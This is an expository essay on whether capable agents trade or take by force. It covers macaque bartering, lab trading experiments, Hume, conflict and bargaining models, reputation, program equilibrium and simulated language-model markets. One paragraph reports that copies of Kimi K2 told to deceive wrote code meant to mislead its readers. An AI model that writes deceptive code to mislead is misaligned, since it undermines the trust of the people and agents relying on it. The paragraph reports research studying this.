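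The long-tailed macaques at Uluwatu Temple in Bali barter with people without any laboratory training. They snatch glasses, shoes and phones from visitors and return them when temple staff offer food. Leca, Gunst and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*, filmed this on 273 days and found that the monkeys learn it gradually. Juveniles succeeded in 39 percent of their attempted thefts and adults in 69 percent. When a person tried to get a stolen object back, juveniles completed the exchange 72 percent of the time and adults 92 percent.

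Older monkeys also knew which objects people wanted most. Staff or visitors tried to recover 99 percent of stolen electronic devices and wallets but only 8 percent of empty containers. Leca and colleagues offered monkeys a choice between a medium-value object, such as a hat, and a high-value one, such as a phone. Adults took the more valuable object in 70 of 80 trials, while juveniles took it in 45 of 80, which could be chance. Adults holding a valuable object waited for more food and were more likely to refuse the kind they liked least.

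A macaque that returns a stolen phone for an egg is making an exchange, because it gives up the phone to get the egg. But the visitor ends up no better off than before the theft, so the episode as a whole is a ransom. The macaques got better at bargaining as they got better at stealing, and both skills depend on people who would rather hand over food than fight to get a phone back.

### Undergraduates in a virtual village

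People are much better than any other animal at seeing new deals, but they usually grow up surrounded by trade, so it's hard to tell whether they would think of trading unprompted. Crockett, Smith and Wilson tried to find out by giving people a reason to trade without telling them that they could. The figures below come from their 2006 working paper, *Exchange and Specialization as a Discovery Process*, which preceded their 2009 article.

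The subjects were students at George Mason University, and each had a house and a field on a computer screen. In each of about forty rounds, a subject divided ten seconds between producing red and blue goods, then had ninety seconds to drag the goods into a house. Half the subjects earned money for every three reds combined with one blue, and the other half for every two blues combined with one red. The instructions said that earnings depended on the items "moved to your house", but didn't mention that subjects could drag items into other people's houses. Subjects could also type messages in a shared chat room.

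A subject who worked alone could earn 30 or 26 cents a round, depending on type. If everyone specialised fully and traded at the competitive price, they would earn 90 or 80 cents. But a subject who specialised fully and found nobody to trade with would earn nothing. Subjects did not know in advance how much they could produce or what types the others were.

Crockett and colleagues ran eighteen sessions in this form, six for each group size. Sixteen of the eighteen groups discovered that they could exchange, eight of them in the first round and four more in the second. The two that never did were pairs, and two other pairs took eighteen or nineteen rounds. The table gives the results after the last rest break. It counts subjects as specialists if they spent at least 90 percent of their production time on the good in which they had a comparative advantage. The share of possible gains is zero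 if subjects earn only what they could have earned alone.

| Group size | Groups that discovered exchange | Specialists | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 6 | 50% | almost 50% |
| 4 | 6 of 6 | 77% | about 50% |
| 8 | 6 of 6 | 22% | just over 20% |

Pairs varied widely around their average. Three got almost all of the gains and three got almost none. In larger groups, nearly everyone tried trading with nearly everyone else, but most of the gains went to pairs of opposite specialists who had settled into trading with each other. In the groups of eight, many subjects gave up looking for such a partner and went back to working alone. Groups of four did no better when Crockett and colleagues gave them a full table of what they could produce.

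How the groups formed mattered more. In another six sessions, eight subjects started as four separate pairs, merged into two groups of four halfway through, and then became one group of eight. Three of these groups made steady progress towards the full gains from the start, two improved shortly after the final merger, and one stayed near what its members could have earned alone. Two-thirds of the subjects ended up specialising and earning at least double what they could have earned alone, and each of them traded only with their original partner. These subjects came from the same university as those in the ordinary groups of eight, so the difference probably came from how they met.

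None of the groups invented anything like a double auction. The students achieved a smaller share of their potential gains than Gode and Sunder's random programs, but the programs had an easier task because they never had to decide what to produce. The students lost most of their potential gains by failing to specialise. Once their goods were made, they missed few of the remaining opportunities to trade.

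These experiments support the natural-law view on one point, since people who could gain by exchanging usually found out that they could. But the students had been buying things all their lives. Crockett and colleagues reply that people can trade every day without understanding how trade makes specialisation worthwhile. That may explain why the students were slow to specialise, but it doesn't show that they would have thought of swapping goods without the habit of buying. Artificial agents that had learned nothing from people would make a cleaner test.

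### Whether only humans have property

Smith (2011), in *Exchange, Specialization, and Property as a Discovery Process*, asks how exchange, specialisation and property might emerge together. His co-author Bart Wilson later gave property the central place in *The Property Species* (2020), arguing that all human beings, and only human beings, have property in things. By this he means more than physical possession. Because humans think in symbols, a woman can regard a spear as hers even when it is leaning against a tree a mile away, and other people who have learned the same custom will regard it as hers too. Wilson thinks property ultimately rests on such customs rather than on legal rights. If he is right, this would explain why other animals would not barter, since a swap means little unless both sides understand that the spear now belongs to somebody else.

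Brosnan and colleagues offer a similar explanation for chimpanzees. Chimpanzees respect one another's possession of what they are holding, but they seem to have no norm that protects an item once its owner puts it down. An animal that has to carry everything it owns cannot build up a surplus of one good, and it will seldom meet a partner when each is carrying what the other wants.

This may well explain why chimpanzees do not trade with one another in the wild, but it doesn't explain why the Texas chimpanzees ate their apples instead of trading them. Each chimpanzee had control of thirty pieces, and the experimenters never took food without giving something in return. Brosnan and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may also fear that a partner will run off with both foods. The experimenters never did that either, so the fear would have to come from experience with others.

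The claim that only humans trade is also too broad, because animals exchange grooming for food or support, which does not require anyone to own a stock of anything. If property means control that others respect, some animals also have property beyond what they can grip. In lazuli buntings, a songbird that Hammerstein and Noë discuss, an established male lets dull-coloured younger males settle on the edge of his territory, and in return he fathers some of the chicks they raise.

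Wilson can reply that a bunting has no concept of "mine", which is probably true. But his thesis is then about a way of thinking that depends on symbols and shared customs. Humans may be the only living species that thinks this way, but that would not rule out other minds with symbols and customs doing so.

### Which abilities matter

*The Cognitive Foundations of Economic Exchange* (Diau, 2025) proposes that reciprocal exchange needs three abilities. An agent has to recognise particular partners, predict whether each will return a favour, and adjust what it gives according to what it gets back. Diau ran no experiments, and much of his evidence comes from chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have all three abilities but rarely barter, so the list seems incomplete as an account of barter.

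Animals may lack the patience to trade food for food, because they have to part with something they could eat now. Brosnan and colleagues found that chimpanzees that began a session by eating their cucumber were more likely to change strategy than those that began by trading it. They see a link to self-control, but the study included only ten animals, so the evidence is weak. Tokens seem to make waiting easier. Monkeys usually fail a task in which they must reach for the smaller of two treats to get the larger, but Chen and colleagues' capuchins had no trouble choosing the experimenter who displayed less food when they were trading discs.

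The ability to make an offer also matters. In the capuchin and chimpanzee experiments, a human held out an empty hand and displayed the food, so the animal only had to accept. The Texas chimpanzees that held out everything except their popcorn had apparently understood that something was wanted, but had no way to ask what. In the virtual village, the two members of one pair each worked alone for seventeen rounds, until one typed in the chat "wonder if u can give me objects". They agreed to make one colour each and specialised completely in the next round.

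General intelligence is therefore not necessary for exchange, since evolution or the rules of an auction can take its place. But it lets agents make deals that neither evolution nor a designer has prepared for them, especially if they can also make offers in language. Whether it is sufficient depends on whether agents need only discover exchange or must also capture most of the gains. Sixteen of the eighteen groups of students discovered exchange, which is about as much as supporters of the natural-law view could hope for from an hour and a half in a laboratory. But the groups of eight, all of which discovered it, still missed almost four-fifths of the possible gains on average.

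## When taking pays better than trading

An agent that fully understands an offer to trade may still prefer to take the goods. Mises thought that any reasonable being must see the rewards of cooperation, but such a being can also see when robbery would bring more. That depends partly on how well the victim can resist.

### Rational creatures too weak to resist

David Hume describes the extreme case in section 3 of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagines a rational species that lives among humans but is so weak in body and mind that it can never resist them or make them feel its resentment. He thinks we would have a duty of humanity to treat these creatures gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing. They would have to give up whatever we wanted and would keep the rest only by our permission. Hume thinks society requires some equality,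 so he instead calls this arrangement "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other".

Hume's conclusion follows from his view of justice, by which he mainly means rules about property and promises. He thinks people keep these rules only because they are useful. The rules would have no use if everyone had more than enough, or if people cared about their neighbours as much as about themselves. People also drop them after a shipwreck or in a famine, when the rules no longer protect anyone. Between these extremes the rules are worth having, partly because they let owners transfer goods by consent, which makes commerce possible. He argues that humans would have no use for such rules with creatures that could not hurt them.

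He may be drawing this conclusion too quickly. Later in the same section, he writes that people should keep what they produce because this encourages them to work. A master who wants another harvest next year has the same reason to let the creatures keep part of this one. But the master could change his mind at any time, so this arrangement would be closer to permission than to property.

Both parties in Hume's story are rational, and the creatures have things that the humans want, yet nobody exchanges anything. Hume's reasoning depends on the creatures' inability to do harm, so it would apply equally to brilliant creatures with no means of defence. This answers the objection that the creatures, being weak in mind as well as body, are not capable enough for the natural law to apply. A defender of the natural-law view could still count the ability to fight back as part of capability, but the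 view would then be a claim about the balance of power between agents rather than their intelligence.

### The price of force

Economists who study conflict treat force as something that agents pay for. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, review models built around a contest function, which gives each side's chance of winning for any combination of weapons. In the most common version, if A has *a* weapons and B has *b*, A wins with probability

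*a*^m / (*a*^m + *b*^m).

The exponent *m* measures how decisive an advantage in weapons is. If A has 20 weapons and B has 10, A wins two-thirds of the time when *m* is 1 and four-fifths of the time when *m* is 2. Hirshleifer compared this version, where only the ratio of weapons matters, with one where only the difference matters. In the second, a lead of ten weapons gives the same odds whether the totals are 20 and 10 or 120 and 110, and an unarmed side still has some chance of winning. As of 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate these functions from data.

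The ratio version shows why taking is more attractive when one side is much stronger. Suppose A and B fight over goods worth 100, *m* is 1, and each chooses its spending to maximise its expected winnings minus its costs. If weapons cost both the same, each spends 25, because beyond that point another unit of spending adds less than one percentage point to the chance of winning. Their combined spending equals half the goods' value. If A can make weapons at 1/99 of B's cost, each spends just under 1, A wins 99 percent of the time, and combined spending falls to about 2 percent of the goods' value.

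Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights*, models agents that divide their resources between production and coercion. In this model, other things being equal, an agent has less power the more its resources are worth in production. A skilled farmer gives up more food than a less skilled one for each hour spent on weapons, so the less skilled farmer has a comparative advantage in fighting. Skaperdas also finds that agents can avoid conflict even when they meet only once, and that they can cooperate while one dominates the other.

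### An economy without trade

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy in which force alone allocates goods. The stock of goods is fixed, and everybody knows how the agents rank in strength. A stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one and loses nothing by doing so, but each agent can consume only a limited amount. The economy is in a jungle equilibrium when no agent wants anything it could take from a weaker agent or from the unheld goods.

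In one equilibrium, the strongest agent takes the bundle of goods it likes best, the second strongest takes the best of what remains, and so on down the ranking. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, under standard assumptions about preferences, this is the only equilibrium and it is Pareto-optimal. Any rearrangement that harmed nobody would have to leave the strongest agent's bundle unchanged, because no other available bundle is as good for it. The same would then be true of the second strongest agent, and so on to the weakest.

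One of their examples compares the jungle with a market. A chief owns several houses but wants only gold, and each of several merchants has gold but wants only a house. If the merchants buy, the richest gets his favourite house and the next richest gets his favourite of the rest. If the chief is weaker than all the merchants, and richer merchants are stronger than poorer ones, each merchant takes the house he would have bought.

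Nobody has traded in the jungle, yet there are no gains left to collect. This undermines the natural-law argument that capable agents must end up trading because they would otherwise leave gains uncollected. The outcome can still be terrible for the weak, since an allocation can be Pareto-optimal even if the last agent in the ranking gets nothing. In his closing remarks, Rubinstein calls the article a rhetorical exercise and says he is not recommending coercion. He wanted to show that textbook arguments for markets can make coercion look just as good.

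The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If nobody's consumption had a limit, the strongest agent would take everything. *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* (Houba, Luttens and Weikard, 2017) shows that slightly weaker assumptions about consumption and preferences allow other equilibria, because an agent in the model takes from only one weaker agent at a time. Suppose the strongest agent wants a pair of shoes, but one weaker agent has the left shoe and another has the right. Neither shoe is useful alone, so the strongest agent has no reason to take either one, and the inefficient allocation remains.

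Taking causes more problems when goods have to be produced. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that a strong agent may seize the materials for one production method even when another would serve it equally well and leave more for everyone else. Their main model also assumes a fixed supply of goods, as simple models of exchange do, so it doesn't account for people who stop planting because someone else will take the crop.

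### Taking once or trading for years

The loss of future gains from trade can be enough to make a strong agent trade instead of take. Suppose A can try to seize goods worth 100 from B, with a 99 percent chance of success and a cost of 5. The attempt is worth 0.99 × 100 − 5 = 94 to A, but A can make it only once, and B will never deal with A again. If A trades instead, it gains 10 now and 10 in every later period.

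The value of trading depends on A's discount factor, which is what one unit in the next period is worth to A today. With a discount factor of *d*, the whole series of trades is worth 10/(1 − *d*). Trading is worth 100 if *d* is 0.9, so A trades, but only about 67 if *d* is 0.85, so A seizes the goods. The two options are equal when *d* is about 0.89. A low discount factor can reflect risk as well as impatience. If there is a 10 percent chance each period that B will die or move away, even a perfectly patient A should use a discount factor of 0.9.

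In general, A does better to seize the goods if

*pV* − *C* > *g*/(1 − *d*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of the goods, *C* is the cost of the attempt and *g* is the gain from each trade. The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Value of seizing | Trading is better if *d* is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 0.89 |
| The attempt costs 40 | 59 | 0.83 |
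| B is as strong as A, so *p* is 50% | 45 | 0.78 |
| The struggle destroys half the goods | 44.5 | 0.78 |
| 60 of the 100 is B's skill, which A cannot seize | 34.6 | 0.71 |

The last two rows describe protection that does not depend on strength. A weak agent is safer if its wealth would not survive an attack, or if its main asset is a skill it has to use willingly. A robber can steal a surgeon's instruments but not her ability to operate. A could still try to force B to work, but would then have to guard and supervise B.

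Patience favours trade here because the loot is a single sum. If A can seize something that keeps producing, patience may favour the attack. Suppose B owns an orchard that would yield 12 to A in every period, while trade would yield 10. With a discount factor of 0.5, trading is worth 20 and seizing the orchard is worth 0.99 × 24 − 5, or about 19, so A trades. At 0.9, trading is worth 100 but seizing is worth about 114. The one-off loss from attacking matters less when A cares more about the future.

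A review by Garfinkel and Skaperdas describes a similar effect. Parties that settle each period have to keep arming, whereas a victory can improve the winner's position for a long time. A party that cares enough about the future may therefore fight, even though settling would be better in the short run. So a defender of the natural-law view can't assume that far-sighted agents will be peaceful.

### Why fighting leaves room for a deal

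Even if A would gain more by fighting than by trading, A would rather get the goods without a fight. The political scientist James Fearon made this the starting point of his theory of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives an example in which two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War has an expected value of $30 for each state, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

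The same reasoning works when the sides are unequal. Let the disputed goods be worth 1, *p* be A's chance of winning, and *c* and *k* be the costs of war to A and B. A will accept any share above *p* − *c*. B will accept any share above 1 − *p* − *k*, which leaves A less than *p* + *k*. The gap between A's two limits is *c* + *k*, so a deal is always possible if fighting costs anything. Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, that the two agree about *p*, and that they can divide the goods as finely as they like.

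A deal of this kind may be tribute. In the seizure example, A expects 94 from an attack. If B loses 5 by resisting, it expects to end up with 1 − 5 = −4, so it would rather surrender everything than fight. They can avoid a fight if B hands over anything between 94 and 100. Both are then better off than if they had fought, but B is far worse off than if it had never met A. The tribute creates no gains from trade, because A gives up only the attack it threatened, much as the macaques at Uluwatu give visitors back their own phones. If A also protected B from other raiders, the part of the tribute given in return for that protection would be exchange.

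Fearon's argument therefore supports the natural-law view less than it seems to. It explains why capable agents would negotiate, but the terms they reach depend on what each could do to the other. Rubinstein makes a similar point about the jungle. When everyone knows who is stronger, the stronger agent can persuade the weaker one to hand over its goods without resistance, so an economy can run on force even when no violence is visible.

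### When agents fight anyway

One reason Fearon gives for why even fully rational states still go to war is private information. If both sides in the $100 example are sure of winning, each expects $80 from war, and no division can give them both that much. They could in principle compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Fearon cites the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Japan knew much more than Russia about both sides' forces, and Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan too weak to attack. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and Japan could not have explained how it planned to win without spoiling the plan.

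The two sides may also know everything relevant but be unable to rely on each other's promises. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of meeting again doesn't help, because whoever mistakenly trusts the other will be dead. States face the same problem if striking first brings a large enough advantage. Suppose that in the $100 example whoever attacks first wins 80 percent of the time. Each side then needs at least $60 to refrain from attacking, but there is only $100 to divide.

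A shift in power creates another commitment problem. Suppose A and B divide goods worth 100 in every period, and both have a discount factor of 0.9, so the whole series is worth 1,000 today. The winner of a war gets everything from then on. B has a 50 percent chance of winning today but only a 10 percent chance from the next period on, and a war would cost B 50.

If B attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 1,000 − 50 = 450. If it waits, A can let it have all 100 in the first period. But after that, A will offer B only enough to stop it from fighting, which is 0.1 × 1,000 − 50 = 50, or 45 at today's value. B can therefore expect at most 145 from waiting, so it attacks. If A would also lose 50 by fighting, both would have preferred a deal that gave B 46 in every period, worth 460 to B and 540 to A. But A will have no reason to keep giving B 46 once it is stronger, and B knows this. In Fearon's analysis,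 the weakening side fights to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't fear a later attack. He thinks German leaders in 1914 were more willing to risk war partly because Russia's military power was growing.

The same problem can prevent an ordinary sale. Before the Winter War of 1939, the Soviet Union wanted some small Finnish islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland was reluctant to give them up, partly because it expected Stalin to use his stronger position to demand more. An agent may refuse a good price for something that would help the buyer coerce it later. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's review, opening trade in a resource that two sides are fighting over can lead them to arm more, and the cost of the extra arms can exceed the gains from trade.

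Fearon gives less weight to indivisible goods as a cause of war. Two princes cannot both sit on one throne, but one could accept money or land instead, or they could draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. If rivals refuse such arrangements, Fearon thinks the reason is usually their domestic politics or some other obstacle, rather than the indivisibility of the good.

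*War Is in the Error Term* replies that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular dispute ends in war is partly a matter of chance. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies his theory to states competing to build superintelligent AI. It argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds. A state that succeeded could gain power much faster than Russia did before 1914, and its rivals would have little reason to rely on promises it made beforehand.

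### What rough equality secures

Hume's remark that society requires some equality suggests that agents of similar strength will trade, and equality does help. In the seizure example, an A with a discount factor of 0.85 attacks when its chance of success is 99 percent but trades when it is 50 percent, because at 50 percent an attack is worth 45 and trade is still worth 67. Equality also protects both sides better in a settlement. Neither of Fearon's equally matched states has to accept less than $30 of the $100, whereas the weak B might have to give up everything.

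But even equals will attack if they care little enough about the future, or if striking first gives a large advantage. Equality may not last, and the side that expects to fall behind has a reason to fight before it does. Peace between equals can also use a lot of resources. The two evenly matched sides in the contest each put 25 into weapons, and they may need to put in a similar amount to deter each other even if they never fight. Even if they leave each other alone, they will trade only if they differ enough to gain from it.

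Even when individuals are equals, some can combine against others. Hume observes that men in every country, when united, have enough bodily force to keep women in subjection. He thinks women usually avoid this by breaking up the alliance rather than by matching its strength.

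## What makes agents keep a bargain

Agents that don't want to rob each other can still cheat when one has to deliver first. A merchant who ships wool in spring in return for wine in autumn has nothing left to withhold by the time the wine is due, so the winemaker would do better to keep the wine. If the merchant foresees this and no court will help him, he won't ship the wool.

### The value of the next deal

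Suppose two merchants in distant ports agree to ship each other goods every month, and each has to load his ship before he knows what the other has sent. Each gains 3 if both ship, and 1 from selling at home if neither does. If only one ships, he gets 0 and the other gains 5. In a single month, a merchant does better by sending nothing, whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma and label the payoffs *T* (temptation, 5), *R* (reward, 3), *P* (punishment, 1) and *S* (the sucker's payoff, 0).

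The prospect of further trade can make honesty pay. Suppose each merchant ships until the other fails to, and after that never ships to him again. With a discount factor of *d*, an honest merchant's earnings are worth *R*/(1 − *d*). A merchant who cheats gets *T* once and *P* in every later month, which is worth *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Honesty is at least as good if

*R*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*).

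Multiplying by 1 − *d* and rearranging gives

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

So both merchants keep shipping if next month matters at least half as much to them as this one. The threshold rises with the gain from cheating. If one unusually rich cargo were worth 21 to a thief, *d* would need to be at least 18/20, or 0.9. A partner who has been honest in small deals may therefore still cheat in a large one.

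The argument also assumes that the merchants don't know when their trade will end. If both know which month is the last, they will cheat in that month, since there is no later trade to lose. They then have no reason to be honest the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Even an open-ended relationship makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each merchant expects the other to cheat, both do best to cheat, and this outcome is as stable as honesty.

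Language models show some of this pattern. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language-model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four games of this general kind, with instructions to maximise their own points. On a scale from 0 (everyone cheats) to 100 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 7 in single games, where only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated with any regularity. The average rose to 59 when each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to another with the same partner. The threshold in the paper's prisoner's dilemma is 0.5, as in the merchants' case, so full cooperation was possible, but the models fell well short of it. In a simulation where users kept switching to the models that earned most, the average rose to 99, so weaker models probably caused much of the shortfall.

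### Possession as a convention

Agents can bargain over goods only if they roughly agree on who holds what. The biologist John Maynard Smith showed how such agreement could arise without a court, or even a concept of ownership. In *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (1982), he considers two equally strong animals that both want something worth *V*, where the loser of a fight suffers harm *C*. A "hawk" always fights, and a "dove" retreats from hawks and shares with other doves. An animal that follows the "bourgeois" strategy fights if it was there first and retreats otherwise.

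Suppose the prize is worth *V* = 4 and an injury subtracts *C* = 6. In a population of bourgeois animals nobody fights, and each animal is the holder half the time, so it averages 2. A hawk that enters this population gets 4 when it is the holder. When it is the intruder it has to fight, which is worth (4 − 6)/2 = −1, so it averages 1.5. A dove averages 1, so neither can spread. If an injury subtracted only 2, the hawk would average 2.5 and the convention would collapse. Respect for possession therefore survives in this model only while the loss from injury is greater than the value of the prize. The convention would not protect Hume's defenceless creatures, whom humans could rob at no risk.

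The opposite convention, under which the holder always gives way to the newcomer, is just as stable in theory. The economist Robert Sugden argued that people settle on rules that stand out to everyone, and who got there first is usually easy to see. In *Spontaneous Order* (1989) he describes an unwritten rule about driftwood in a Yorkshire fishing village. The first person on a stretch of shore after high tide could pile up wood above the tideline and put two stones on top, and the others then left the pile alone. The villagers needed no court for this, but they had to share an understanding of what the two stones meant. Agents of different origins might lack that shared understanding even if they were equally clever.

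### Reputation among merchants

Repeated dealing gives weak protection to traders who seldom meet the same partner. Consider a merchant who has a discount factor of 0.9 per month and deals with each of his ten partners once every ten months. His next deal with the same partner has a weight of 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so he cheats. If all ten partners would hear that he cheated and refuse to deal with him, he would start losing trade the next month, at a weight of 0.9, so he does better by being honest.

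The economic historian Avner Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) that the Maghribi traders used reputation to keep their agents honest. These Jewish merchants traded around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century and left hundreds of letters in a Cairo synagogue. They sent goods to one another's ports and relied on agents there to sell them, though an agent could easily lie about the price or pocket the money. Greif describes an agent in Jerusalem whom the traders accused of embezzlement in about 1055. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he compensated his victim.

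Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They argue that the letters give little evidence of a closed coalition that punished cheats collectively, and that the merchants used courts and formal legal documents to settle disputes over agents. Greif replied in the same year that many of the court cases they cite had nothing to do with long-distance trade, where he thinks the law played only a marginal part. Courts and reputation may have worked together, since a merchant who could sue in one port might have had to rely on gossip in another. But given this dispute, the Maghribis are poor evidence that reputation alone could sustain such trade.

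Language models have so far cooperated less when shown a new partner's record than when playing the same partner repeatedly. When Tewolde and colleagues gave the models a new partner every round along with that partner's record, cooperation reached only 32 on the same scale. Adding the records of the partner's earlier partners lowered it to 23, although in theory this information helps to tell a cheat from someone punishing a cheat. The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

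### Reading the other side's code

Greater capability should help agents detect cheating sooner. If a cheated merchant takes six months to find out, the thief collects 5 six times before trade stops. Honesty is then more profitable only if *d*^6 is at least 0.5, which requires a *d* of at least about 0.89 instead of 0.5.

Software agents may also be able to inspect each other before they deal. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out what this could achieve when each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) sets out his simplest example. In the merchants' terms, the program ships the goods if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise keeps them.

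If both merchants submit this program, both ship and gain 3. If one merchant changes his program, even by one character, the other's program keeps its goods, and he gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing his program alone, so the pair is a "program equilibrium". This works even if the merchants deal only once. But two programs that never ship are also in equilibrium, so being able to read each other's code doesn't guarantee honesty, and neither does repetition.

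The identity test is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs using it will cheat each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A sturdier program ships if it can find a proof, within a fixed length limit, that the other program will ship to it. If the limit is large enough, two of these programs will both ship, even though each one's decision depends on the other's.

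The reason is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove that a claim would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the claim itself. If the claim that both programs ship had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and ship, which would make the claim true. The theorem implies that such a proof exists, so both programs find it and ship. Duclaux and colleagues note that nobody can exploit such a program if the system proves only true statements, because the program never ships without a proof that the other side will too.

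Real agents are much harder to read. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) asked language models to predict from source code whether each of 239 short programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time. Programs that acted partly at random were harder to predict. All the programs were far simpler than a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights.

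In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other, and revise them over ten rounds. Copies told to use deception wrote some code whose main purpose appeared to be misleading the reader, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. In a simulated contest between populations playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could persist once established.

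Program equilibrium also assumes that the program a merchant shows is the one that will run, and that it controls the ship. Somebody has to guarantee both, whether by holding the goods in escrow or by running the two programs on a machine that neither merchant can alter, so reading code makes enforcement easier but doesn't fully replace an enforcer.

### New names and copies

The threat to stop trading with a cheat does not deter one who can return under another name. In the merchants' game, a thief who gets a new identity every month earns 5 a month while honest merchants earn 3, and the honest merchants will soon stop shipping to strangers. Software can get new names far more easily than an eleventh-century merchant could.

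Traders can respond by making newcomers wait. Suppose everyone refuses to trade with a new name for its first two months, so that its owner earns 1 a month instead of 3. With a discount factor of 0.8, a thief who starts again loses 2 × (0.8 + 0.64) = 2.88 to gain 2, so stealing leaves the thief worse off. A one-month wait would not be enough, because the thief would lose only 1.6. Waiting also reduces the earnings of honest newcomers, but Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick concluded in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when names are easy to replace.

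An agent that can copy itself could have its copies vouch for one another, which would make a good record easy to fake. But copying could also make agents more reliable. Identical copies are the ideal users of Tennenholtz's program, because each will pass the other's test. If traders could tell that a thousand agents were copies of one model and held them all responsible for what any of them did, then when one stole, the other 999 would lose their trade as well.

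### Deals that honest agents miss

Agents that always keep their bargains may still fail to reach one, because each has a reason to bluff about the price. Suppose a seller and a buyer each value an object at some amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely, and each knows only its own value. Both name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two.

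*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) describes an equilibrium, taken from earlier work on this game, in which a seller who values the object at *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer who values it at *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. They trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48. They don't trade, even though any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have benefited both.

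Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure can yield larger expected gains, as long as both sides take part voluntarily and no outsider adds money. The textbook page *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains the obstacle by calculating how much each trader must gain to tell the truth. If every worthwhile sale went through, a buyer with value *b* would trade with probability *b*, because that is the chance that the seller's value is lower. He could pretend that his value was slightly lower, so he tells the truth only if his expected gain grows with his value at the rate *b*. His gain is then at least *b*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller also needs an average of 1/6. Together they need at least 1/3, but the total gain from trade averages only 1/6.

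The best procedure still captures about 84 percent of the possible gains. The buyer's value exceeds the seller's by *x* with density 1 − *x*, so the possible gains are the integral of *x*(1 − *x*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Under the best procedure, the two trade only when *x* is at least 1/4, so the integral starts at 1/4 and comes to 9/64, which is 27/32 of 1/6. The traders miss 7 in 16 of the worthwhile deals, but these are the deals with the smallest gains.

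Adding traders would reduce the loss, but making them more intelligent would not, because the theorem already assumes they reason perfectly. According to *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, the loss in a double auction with *m* buyers and *m* sellers shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*², so doubling both sides cuts it to roughly a quarter. The limit would disappear if each side could verify the other's value, as software agents that read each other's code might, because the theorem applies only to private values. But a buyer would then have to let the seller see the highest price it was willing to pay.

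### A market of language models

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several kinds of enforcement in one simulated market. Eighteen traders, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit. A trader gained nothing from consuming its own good and 3 from each unit of the other two. A fifth of all stocks spoiled every round. Each trader could trade only with its seven to nine neighbours. A trader that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back. Ng and Shen told each trader that it had no obligation to cooperate and should care only about its own total.

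The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight conditions, all of which let traders send private and public messages. After round 50, Ng and Shen added simple programs they call trolls, which always took the goods and never delivered. There were four trolls at first, eight after round 100 and sixteen after round 150, when they made up almost half the market. The table shows the honest traders' average earnings per round, added up over the rounds.

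| Condition | What it adds to messages | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | If both sides hand a trade to a neutral program, neither can cheat | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Traders can drop neighbours and seek new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | A regulator warns, fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | Nothing | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
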